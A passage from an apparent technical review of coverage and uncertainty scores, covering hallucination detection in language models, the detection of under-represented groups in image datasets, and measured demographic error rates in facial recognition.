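| Agreement among five answers (SAR) | 0.105 | 0.710 | 0.455 | 0.284 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.112 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Token distances, with regression | 0.251 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
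| Token distances and probability | 0.353 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's representations whether its answer is right. Token distances did slightly better than the probe on mathematics and multiple choice, but much worse on trivia than the answer's probability alone. The combination did well on all four datasets and added less than 8% to the running time, whereas methods that generate several answers added at least 315%.

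The method depends heavily on suitable graded answers. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined score on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, its result fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 for probability. A different way of combining the same two signals did better, scoring 0.283.

Density scores did worse in a broader comparison. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested how well 46 uncertainty scores track hallucinations, on four tasks with three models. Hallucinations are statements that the source text or the model's expected knowledge does not support. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the model generates false answers in the same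 way as true ones, so false answers need not have unusual representations. The three models were small and date from 2023, but this explanation would apply to larger ones too.

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) describes a density model trained on pairs of true and false statements to assign high density to the true ones and low density to the false ones. A low density therefore indicates resemblance to known falsehoods, not a lack of training data, so the method is closer to a trained probe than to a coverage score.

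### Counting words and facts in an open corpus

A few developers have published their training text, which lets researchers measure coverage directly. An index for counting phrases in OLMo 2's corpus takes up about 28 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store one layer's representations of that corpus.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues counted how often sequences from questions and answers occurred in the training corpus of RedPajama, another open model family. When the model had to answer from memory, the counts for the question predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 60%. The probability of the answer was a better predictor on all three datasets. Very common answers were often false, apparently because they were stock phrases.

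Adding counts to probabilities helped modestly. On balanced sets of true and false answers, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 64.2% to 73.3% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 13 and 7 points, so the larger gain is uncertain. Some of the false answers that counts helped identify were formatting failures in which the model printed only "Q:".

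Counting facts instead of phrases gives a clearer relationship. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small open model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the data contain no errors.

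Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use such counts while a model is answering. Their system works in two steps:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the people, places and works in the question occur in OLMo 2's corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages for the model.
2. After each sentence, it checks whether the two things that a claim connects ever occur within the same 1,000-token passage. If they never do, it retrieves more passages and has the model rewrite the sentence.

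In one test, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. After the first retrieval, it correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occurred together in the corpus, so the system retrieved more text. The model then corrected its answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

On questions that require combining several facts, the smallest OLMo 2 model answered 20.1% correctly without retrieval, 25.3% with the best competing method and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. OLMo 2's corpus also worked as a stand-in for undisclosed training data. When QuCo-RAG used it for GPT-5-chat, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. Min and colleagues attribute this to the large overlap between the web texts that different developers use. These accuracies depend on the retrieved passages as well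 as the counts, so they don't measure what share of false claims the counts detected.

Exact counts also miss other names for the same thing. A claim about "NYC" could be flagged because the city appears in the corpus as "New York City". A corpus collected in 2024 also can't contain the results of a match played in 2025. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this limit to test OLMo 2 on unseen facts, asking only about events after the model's release.

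### A common misconception

The false belief that people use only 10% of their brains is often repeated and corrected in web text, so neither its words nor their combination would look rare. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, treats true and false text alike.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied a similar kind of error. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and worked, so a model may wrongly give it as his birthplace. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates, and sorted the false answers by how strongly each one depended on the person's name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and recording how much the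 model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the person if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, as AUROC in per cent.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's representation | 69 | 93 |
| Probability of the answer | 49 | 86 |
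| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 48 | 87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 62 | 84 |

Popularity, a rough measure of coverage, did not help flag associated errors. These errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting selected errors that depended strongly on the name. But the last token's representations, which the sorting did not use, also overlapped with those of correct answers. QuCo-RAG would probably miss the Obama error too, since "Obama" and "Chicago" are both common and occur together.

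The results on TruthfulQA, which directly tests common misconceptions, depended on someone identifying the right answers. Removing wrong answers from the reference set improved token-level distance by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and a medical dataset. If misconceptions stay in the reference set, a new answer that repeats one can look typical.

### A rare fact stated correctly

Models do learn some rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model could recall during training and found a net gain of 8% among facts that occurred 1 to 10 times in a training interval and a net loss of 5.2% among those that occurred more than 1,000 times. A count-based rule can therefore flag a correct answer about an obscure person because its count is very low.

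How much harm it does to flag a correct answer depends on how the system responds. QuCo-RAG runs an extra search, which does little harm if the answer was already right. Withholding the answer does more harm. In the least popular third of Cheang and colleagues' categories, about 5% of answers were correct, so withholding them all would have removed about 5 correct answers for every 95 false ones. That may be worthwhile for this small model, but it would be less so for a model that knows more rare facts.

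### Agreement and trained probes

In Agnimo and colleagues' comparison, the scores with the best balance of accuracy and consistency used the model's output probabilities. One of them, Claim-Conditioned Probability, accounts for whether the other words the model might have chosen would change the meaning of a claim. Another, CocoaMSP, combines the probability of an answer with how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Neither was reliable in every setting, and when Llama 2 13B had to answer from a supplied text, answer length predicted unsupported statements with an AUROC of 75%, better than any uncertainty score.

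Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a useful sign of correctness when its mistakes vary more than its correct answers. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that correct answers lay in denser regions than false ones when fewer than half of a model's repeated answers were false. When more than 75% were false, the false answers lay in the denser regions.

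Trained probes were the best signal in Cheang and colleagues' tests, particularly for errors about unfamiliar people, but they may not work on new kinds of question. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, the SAPLMA probe's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.481 to −0.097 when its training data came only from other datasets. Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. Llama refused only 33% of new associated errors after training on errors of that type, compared with 82% of new errors of other types after training on those types. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, since a model's internal signals may be the same for a false answer about a famous person as for a true one.

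## Finding under-represented groups without group labels

Many face datasets contain no record of each person's skin tone, age or gender. Adding these labels by hand is slow, and whoever chooses the categories may leave out the one that matters. Coverage scores seem to offer a way around this. A developer could score every image and check whether the ones that resemble few others mostly show one group of people.

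This use of coverage scores relies on the following argument:

1. A group with few training examples lies in a sparse region of representation space.
2. Coverage scores reveal sparse regions even if nobody has labelled the groups.
3. Models make more errors in sparse regions.
4. So coverage scores can reveal harmful under-representation without group labels.

All three premises have exceptions, and some of the exceptions involve real groups of patients.

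### Rare groups, sparse regions and errors

A small group doesn't necessarily occupy its own region of feature space. A face dataset may contain few left-handed people, but their faces look like everyone else's, so a new left-handed person will have plenty of near neighbours. Having few left-handed people is harmless for most tasks, unless feature collapse has hidden a difference that matters. In face matching, even faces that a system often confuses can lie in dense regions.

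A group can also be absent from the training data and still be easy for the model. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) describes skin-disease classifiers trained only on the lightest skin, types 1 and 2 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a family of inflammatory diseases, accuracy fell as expected, from 31.1% on intermediate skin (types 3 and 4) to 24.3% on the darkest skin (types 5 and 6). For psoriasis, it rose from 49.5% to 75.3%, even though the darkest skin was the least like the training images in tone. This might partly be because the classifier labelled too many images of dark skin as psoriasis, which would raise its accuracy on the true cases.

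The opposite exception is a group that is common but badly labelled, like the neutral faces marked as angry. A coverage score can't detect the bad labels, and ordinary testing may miss them too. Suppose doctors overlook one in five cancers on dark skin, and the same doctors label the test images. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will have a measured accuracy of 100%, even though it misses the same cancers they do.

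*Are generative models fair?* (López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen, 2025) lists underdiagnosis of this kind among several causes of bias, along with differences in image quality and in how hard each group's cases are to predict. Any of these can occur without leaving a gap in the training data.

### An age estimator trained only on men

One direct test of the argument on faces used LUNA, a training method for networks that predict a number. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, designed it for networks that compute a list of features $\phi(x)$ and output a weighted sum of them. Only the weights in this sum count as uncertain. If the noise in the training labels has variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has variance $\tau$ before training, the epistemic variance of a prediction is

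$$u(x) = \phi(x)^\top \left( \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top + \frac{1}{\tau} I \right)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each training example adds a term inside the brackets, which lowers the variance for inputs with similar features. The variance is high when an input's features point in a direction that the training data barely cover, much as with Mahalanobis distance.

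Ordinary training can make this measure useless. The network learns features that fit the training data, but those features may allow only one plausible prediction in a region without data. The model's uncertainty is then about the same in the gap as around it. LUNA avoids this by training several temporary output layers on the same features. Each layer has to fit the training data, and a penalty discourages any two from responding the same way to changes in the input. The network therefore has to learn features that allow different predictions where data are missing. Thakur and colleagues then discard the temporary layers and compute $u(x)$ from the features.

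They tested LUNA on artificial gaps, which they made by sorting a dataset by one feature and removing the middle third. The table shows how much higher the average epistemic uncertainty was in each gap than outside it, along with the root-mean-square errors.

| Dataset and feature with the gap | Change in uncertainty | Error outside the gap | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance, speed relative to length | +59% | 1.16 | 0.57 |
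| Concrete strength, cement | +56% | 5.50 | 7.12 |
| Concrete strength, superplasticiser | +416% | 4.92 | 10.13 |
| Boston house prices, rooms per dwelling | −11% | 3.34 | 3.17 |
| Boston house prices, lower-status residents | +29% | 3.57 | 3.92 |
| Boston house prices, pupil–teacher ratio | +61% | 3.58 | 3.34 |

Uncertainty rose in five of the six gaps, whereas the same kind of model with ordinary training detected only the yacht gap. But error rose in only three gaps and halved in the yacht gap. A model can often fill in a gap using the data on either side. Apart from the large increase for superplasticiser, most of the differences in error are small compared with the variation between random splits of the data. None of the nine methods compared detected the gap in rooms per dwelling.

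In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Lorsung (2021) used LUNA to train an age estimator on 26,375 faces of male actors from a Wikipedia dataset. The test images were 10,918 faces of other men and 10,918 of women.

| Faces | Average error in years | Epistemic uncertainty compared with the training faces |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the training data | 9.52 | – |
| Unseen men | 10.22 | +14% |
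| Women | 11.78 | +168% |

The average uncertainty was about 2.4 times as high for women, the group missing from the training data, as for unseen men. But the error was only 15% higher, or about a year and a half. Treating the uncertainty as a measure of harm would have greatly overestimated the effect of leaving women out. The age estimator was often wrong by ten years even for men, so it had less accuracy to lose on unfamiliar faces.

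These are averages, so they don't show how well the uncertainty for a single face indicates whether that face belongs to the missing group. An AUROC for women against unseen men would have measured this.

In a second experiment, Lorsung left everyone aged 30 to 40 out of the training data. Average uncertainty was 27% above the training level for the missing ages, compared with 2% for unseen faces of the included ages. The signal was much weaker than the one for women, probably because a 35-year-old looks similar to the 29- and 41-year-olds the model had seen.

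### Absent groups and scarce groups

Lorsung concludes that LUNA's uncertainty can identify people from under-represented groups. But the training set contained no women at all, and total exclusion is much easier to detect than scarcity. The formula for $u(x)$ shows why. Suppose one feature equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and ignore all the other features. If $\sigma^2$ and $\tau$ are both 1 and the training data contain $n$ members of the group, the variance for a new member is

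$$u = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The variance is 1 when the training data contains no members of the group, 0.1 when it contains nine, and 0.01 when it contains 99. Other features could easily contribute more than 0.01, so the group would no longer stand out. Yet 99 faces may be far too few for a network to learn how members of that group age. Lorsung's experiment would have been more informative if the training set had included a few hundred women.

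Lu, Lemay and colleagues studied scarcity in real medical data in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021). They trained a network on mammograms from 33 clinics to classify breast density into four categories. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran each image through the network 100 times, switching off a random part each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. The table also shows the network's agreement with radiologists, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

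| Group | Share of the data | Agreement | Variance of predictions (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 80.7% | 0.647 | 3.5 |
| Black patients | 13.1% | 0.641 | 3.9 |
| Hispanic patients | 3.7% | 0.573 | 4.3 |
| Asian patients | 1.8% | 0.627 | 3.5 |
| Other patients | 0.7% | 0.625 | 3.7 |
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 3.4 |
| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 | 3.7 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 | 3.2 |
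| Other scanners | 2.5% | 0.551 | 5.9 |

Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race. Asian patients supplied 1.8% of the data and white patients 80.7%, but the two groups had the same average uncertainty. This is probably because race has little effect on how a mammogram looks, so examples from the large group also help the model with the small ones.

The results for Hispanic patients depend on the measure of uncertainty. Hispanic patients had the lowest agreement and the highest variance, but their uncertainty based on the top softmax probability was slightly lower than that of white patients (0.285 versus 0.287). Rarer groups also did not always have lower agreement, since Asian patients were rarer than Hispanic patients but had better agreement.

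The type of scanner changes the image itself, and Lu and colleagues found a moderate relationship between the number of examples from a scanner and uncertainty. The rarest scanners had by far the highest variance and the lowest agreement. The ADS scanner was an exception. It supplied only 5.4% of the data and had below-average agreement, but it also had the lowest variance of all, so an audit that ranked scanners by variance alone would have put it last.

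Uncertainty followed the rarity of the density categories much more closely. The variance was 0.0050 for extremely dense breasts, which made up 7.1% of the data, and 0.0033 for the most common category, which made up 43.2%. The network was trained to tell these categories apart, so its representations had to encode them, while the task created no comparable need to encode race. This test measured uncertainty about the network's weights, so a score based on distance from the training data might have given different results.

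### Skin images that are hard to rebuild

Dermatology is a harder case for the argument, because skin tone is visible in the images. Two dermatology studies used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, called latent variables, and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each one. The decoder approximately rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from the corresponding bell curves.

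*Are generative models fair?* found the standard deviations useless as a measure of uncertainty for finding under-represented groups. López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen trained separate VAEs on images of light skin, images of dark skin and an equal mixture of the two. Reconstruction errors differed between light-skin and dark-skin test images, but the average standard deviations did not.

The later study, López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content*, proposed a score called SLUG (Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Global). It measures how much a rebuilt image could change if the VAE's weights changed in ways that the training data hardly constrain:

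$$\text{SLUG}(x) = \operatorname{Tr}\left( J(x)\,(I - UU^\top)\,J(x)^\top \right)$$

The matrix $J(x)$ records how much each pixel of the rebuilt image would change if each weight changed slightly. The columns of $U$ are the combinations of weights that the training data determine most firmly, and multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes them. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the remaining variance over all the pixels. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, too many to process one at a time, so López-Pérez and colleagues estimated the sum from 500 random combinations of pixels.

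The training images came from Fitzpatrick17k, which contains 16,577 skin photographs. Each VAE was trained on 1,668 images showing only light skin (types 1 and 2), only dark skin (types 5 and 6), or half of each. The test sets contained 512 images of each kind, and the experiment was run ten times. SLUG correlated strongly with reconstruction error on individual images and tracked the differences in error between light and dark skin for all three training sets. On a separate set of 4,901 images from sub-Saharan Africa, both error and SLUG increased with darker skin.

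SLUG flagged the group on which the model performed worse, but it did not show that the group had too few training images. Error and uncertainty were higher for dark skin even when the VAE had trained only on dark skin. That training also gave worse results than the equal mixture, including on dark skin. In the earlier study, however, error on dark skin kept falling as the share of dark-skin images in the training data rose to 100%, so the benefit of adding more of them seems to depend on the details of training.

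López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the images of dark skin may be more varied, perhaps because the collectors accepted less uniform images from patients who were harder to recruit. The groups may also differ in the conditions shown. In the earlier study, the examples of light skin showed clearly outlined lesions, while those of dark skin showed diffuse rashes, and the mix of diseases varied substantially between the groups. If either explanation is right, a developer who responded to a high SLUG score by matching the number of images in each group would reduce the gap but not close it.

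SLUG can also map uncertainty across the pixels of a single image. In four examples from another skin collection, the maps highlighted rulers, ink and a patch, which are the kinds of objects diagnostic models are known to use as shortcuts. The VAE rebuilt these objects well, so rebuilding error didn't reveal them. Two of the lesions also had high uncertainty, though less than the objects. Such maps can help show what is unusual about an image, which a single-number score doesn't. But they take much more computation, which López-Pérez and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work for large images.

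### Showing rare faces to the model more often

A developer can also use coverage during training, by showing the model more of the images that seem rare. The best-known example is the debiasing variational autoencoder, which Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, applied to face detection. Their system works as follows:

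1. **Encoder.** A network reads each image and outputs its answer, "face" or "no face", together with a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable.
2. **Latent variables.** A decoder rebuilds each face from these variables, which forces them to record how faces differ. By changing one variable at a time and looking at the rebuilt face, Amini and colleagues found variables that corresponded to skin tone, hair, gender, age and the direction of the head. Nobody had labelled these features. For images without a face, the system trains only the answer.
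3. **Histograms.** Before each pass through the training data, the system computes the latent variables of every face and makes one histogram per variable. The histogram shows how common each range of values is.
4. **Sampling weights.** Each face gets a weight that is high if its values are rare.
5. **Resampling.** The system draws its training batches according to these weights. It then recalculates the histograms for the next pass, because the latent variables change as the network learns.

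The weight of a face $x$ is

$$W(x) \propto \prod_i \frac{1}{\hat{Q}_i(z_i(x)) + \alpha}$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the value of the $i$-th latent variable and $\hat{Q}_i$ is the frequency of that value in its histogram. The constant $\alpha$ limits how strongly the system favours rare values.

Suppose there is only one latent variable, and one face has a value with frequency 0.50 while another has a value with frequency 0.01. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, their weights are $1/0.51 \approx 1.96$ and $1/0.02 = 50$, so the system draws the rare face about 25 times as often as the common one. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weights are $1/0.60 \approx 1.67$ and $1/0.11 \approx 9.09$, and the system draws the rare face about 5.5 times as often. Even with $\alpha = 0.01$, the system draws only about half as many faces with the rare value as with the common value, compared with a fiftieth as many without resampling.

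Amini and colleagues trained and validated their models on 200,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA and 200,000 images without people. They tested them on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of 1,270 photographs of African and European parliamentarians labelled by gender and skin tone (lighter or darker). The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of skin tone and gender, along with the variance and standard deviation of those four accuracies, the latter in percentage points.

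| Resampling | Mean accuracy | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.13% | 28.84 | 5.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 95.84% | 25.43 | 5.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 96.47% | 18.08 | 4.3 |
| α = 0.01 | 97.13% | 9.49 | 3.1 |
| α = 0.001 | 97.36% | 9.43 | 3.1 |

Accuracy rose significantly for darker-skinned men and hardly changed for lighter-skinned men, who already had the highest accuracy. The ordinary model also lacked a decoder, so some of the improvement could come from learning to reconstruct faces. But the models with a decoder all had the same design and improved as $\alpha$ fell, so resampling itself evidently helped.

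Every photograph in the test contains a face, and the system counted a success if the model reported a face in any of the many patches it scanned in each photograph. A model that reported a face in every patch would have scored 100% for all four groups, so the accuracies don't show whether resampling also made the model more likely to report a face where there was none. Amini and colleagues monitored accuracy on validation images that included non-faces, but not separately by group.

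The model was never as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Amini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of darker-skinned men in the training data. Sampling a photograph 25 times as often gives it more influence on the model but adds no new faces, so a larger dataset might help more.

The system also does not identify demographic groups. The ten faces with the highest weights included people with darker skin, but also people with hats, glasses, shadows across the face or a tilted gaze. The ten with the lowest weights looked alike in skin tone, hair colour and background, and all faced forwards. Including more hats and shadows is useful for training a face detector, but in a dataset audit a high weight shows only that something about the photograph is rare. Someone still has to look at the images and decide what they have in common, as Papernot and McDaniel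 did with their basketball players.

The separate histograms can miss a group that is rare only as a combination of common features. Suppose a dataset of faces is 49% men with darker skin, 49% women with lighter skin, 1% women with darker skin and 1% men with lighter skin. Half the faces have darker skin and half are women, so if one latent variable records skin tone and another records gender, every value has a frequency of 0.50. All the faces then get the same weight, and resampling doesn't increase the share of women with darker skin. The method assumes the latent variables are independent, which VAE training encourages but can't guarantee. A joint histogram would find the rare combination, but with 20 variables and ten ranges per variable it would have $10^{20}$ cells, most of them empty.

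Another approach to rare combinations, from a PhD thesis by Stone, uses Bayesian networks to reduce bias without labels, on the basis that images that go against the main correlations in a dataset tend to have higher epistemic uncertainty. In this example, the higher uncertainty could bring the darker-skinned women to a developer's attention, provided the network doesn't ignore the features that make them unusual.

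*De-biasing a Facial Detection System Using VAE* (Kandge, Kandge et al., 2022) rebuilt the debiasing autoencoder and trained it on two datasets. Both versions did better than ordinary classifiers for all four groups of parliamentarians, but their combined accuracy was about 71% with the first dataset and 79% with the second, far below the original 97%. Results were nearly equal across groups with the second dataset, while some differences remained with the first. This supports the direction of the original result but not its size. The second dataset was almost three times as large as the first, and the networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

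Others have adapted the method to different tasks. *Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores* (2021) describes a version that classifies gender, and *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) applies the method to a dataset in which happy faces are over-represented.

### Searching a dataset for gaps

Auditors can look for sparse regions of the data before anyone trains the final model. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* demonstrates a tool for this on 2,000 handwritten digits. An autoencoder reduces each image to ten numbers, and the tool lists the images with the fewest similar images nearby. The list contained several oddly shaped 5s and 7s, which suggests that the dataset has too few digits written that way. According to DataEval, some of the other listed images may simply be outliers.

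An outlier and a member of an under-represented group can have the same score. A dataset's only photograph of a person with a facial tattoo will be far from its nearest neighbours, and so will a photograph ruined by a camera fault. The developer should probably collect more photographs like the first and delete the second. A tool that lists the least-covered 1% of images will also flag images in every dataset, even a well-balanced one.

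Searching a dataset can't reveal a group that is missing entirely, because the dataset has no images of that group to flag. Lorsung could detect the absence of women only by giving the age estimator photographs of women. Someone therefore has to think of the missing group and obtain examples of it, which removes much of the benefit of working without labels.

*Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (Parthasarathy and Johansson, 2020) makes this step explicit by defining under-representation as a mismatch between the dataset and a distribution an engineer specifies in advance. The motivating example is a self-driving car whose training images come only from motorways. A coverage tool could pick out the rarest motorway scenes, but the engineer has to know that the car will also meet pedestrians near schools.

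When the real images have no suitable labels, Parthasarathy and Johansson generate artificial images from the engineer's specification and check which ones are unfamiliar to a model trained on the real dataset. They tested this on drawings of circles and squares. The specification called for shapes of many sizes, positions and brightnesses, but most drawings in the dataset were large, bright and centred. They trained networks to tell circles from squares, then used the networks' softmax confidence, adjusted to spread out its values, to identify artificial shapes of kinds that the dataset lacked. The best networks did this with an AUROC of about 85%. Because the engineer chose the size, position and brightness of each artificial shape, the flagged shapes show which of these properties the dataset is missing.

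The same approach would be harder with faces because it needs a generator that can produce realistic people from every relevant group. A generator trained on the same unbalanced photographs might do worst on the groups the audit is meant to find.

The specification also sets how many examples of a group the dataset should have, which a coverage score can't do. About 13% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k show skin of types 5 and 6. That would be far too few for a clinic in Kampala but might be more than enough for one in Copenhagen, even though each image would have the same coverage score in both places.

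## Documented bias in facial recognition and the part played by training data

Researchers and government laboratories have measured how often facial recognition systems make mistakes on different groups of people. They test on photographs of people whose group is already known, so they can compare error rates between groups without a coverage score. The tests rarely show why the rates differ, because developers of commercial systems seldom disclose their training data.

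### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), the study that made the problem famous, tested three commercial gender classifiers, not face recognition systems. Buolamwini and Gebru built the test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians. Amini and colleagues later used it to test their debiasing method. The table shows the share of people whose gender each classifier got wrong.

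| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

All three companies' systems were about 88% to 94% accurate overall, but those figures hid the errors on darker-skinned women. Dark skin alone can't explain those errors, at least for Face++, which was about equally accurate on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

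Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the companies' training data, but they showed that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two public face datasets of the time. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the companies' datasets were similar.

### NIST's tests of 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people were citing results on gender classification as evidence against face recognition, even though face recognition works differently. Their study for NIST tested recognition directly, running 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

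False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In verification with good application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. False positives were also more common among children and elderly people than among middle-aged adults.

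False negatives followed a different pattern, which changed with the photographs. In mugshots, Black Americans had the lowest false negative rate of any group, but they had more false positives than white Americans. In the lower-quality border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others.

Some search algorithms, including NEC's and one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NEC's was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

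### Current NIST results

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2019. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described putting a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searching for it with ten recent algorithms. They could find it even from a full side view of him taken ten years later.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between groups remained in the latest verification results. In Grother's talk, one algorithm's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where the men were born, with the same threshold used for everyone.

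Adding women and other ages widens the range. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, lists the same algorithm's rates as about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These rates come from comparing people of the same sex, age group and country, who are most likely to be mistaken for one another.

The same document describes NIST's current test of database searches. The database holds about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of 350,000 people, and NIST searches it with 858,000 better photographs. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database wrongly return a match. At that threshold, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times higher.

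That factor of 200 partly reflects who is in the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many chances of a false match with someone from her own group. If an algorithm compares the photograph separately with every entry, the false positive rate for group $i$ is approximately

$$\text{FPIR}_i \approx \sum_j n_j\, \text{FMR}_{ij}$$

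where $n_j$ is the number of database entries from group $j$ and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the rate at which the algorithm confuses a person from group $i$ with one from group $j$. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a factor of about 60, which belongs to the algorithm.

NIST illustrates the formula with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes, about 20% of searches for women and 0.8% of searches for men give a false positive. Women have the higher rate even though they are a minority in the database. Adding more women to the database would raise their rate further, whereas adding women to the training data might lower it.

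Algorithms still differ greatly. After correcting for the size of each group, NIST found that one algorithm's false match rate was about 4 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women, and another's was about 60 times as high.

### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software they use, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec.

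The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly from acting agencies but including some teenage police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. Because the groups were equal in size, the database could not have produced the kind of imbalance in NIST's test. The test photographs were also generally good, and although they included selfies and outdoor pictures, all were in focus and showed the whole face.

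With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and counted how many returned a candidate above a given threshold. The table shows these false positives and the share of people in the database whom the software found at the strictest threshold.

| Group | False positives at 0.75 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Correctly identified at 0.9 |
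|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times that for Black men, a difference that the average for Black subjects does not show. Black men had a low false positive rate, but the software was also the most likely to miss them when they were in the database. Asian subjects had many false positives and few misses, as would happen if the software gave pairs of Asian faces higher similarity scores in general, whether or not the two photographs showed the same person.

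The gaps are statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain. White people made up 168 of the 401 subjects and therefore probably about 1,600 of the searches, so their rate of 0.04% is about one false positive. One more false positive among white subjects would have halved the ratio between the Black and white rates.

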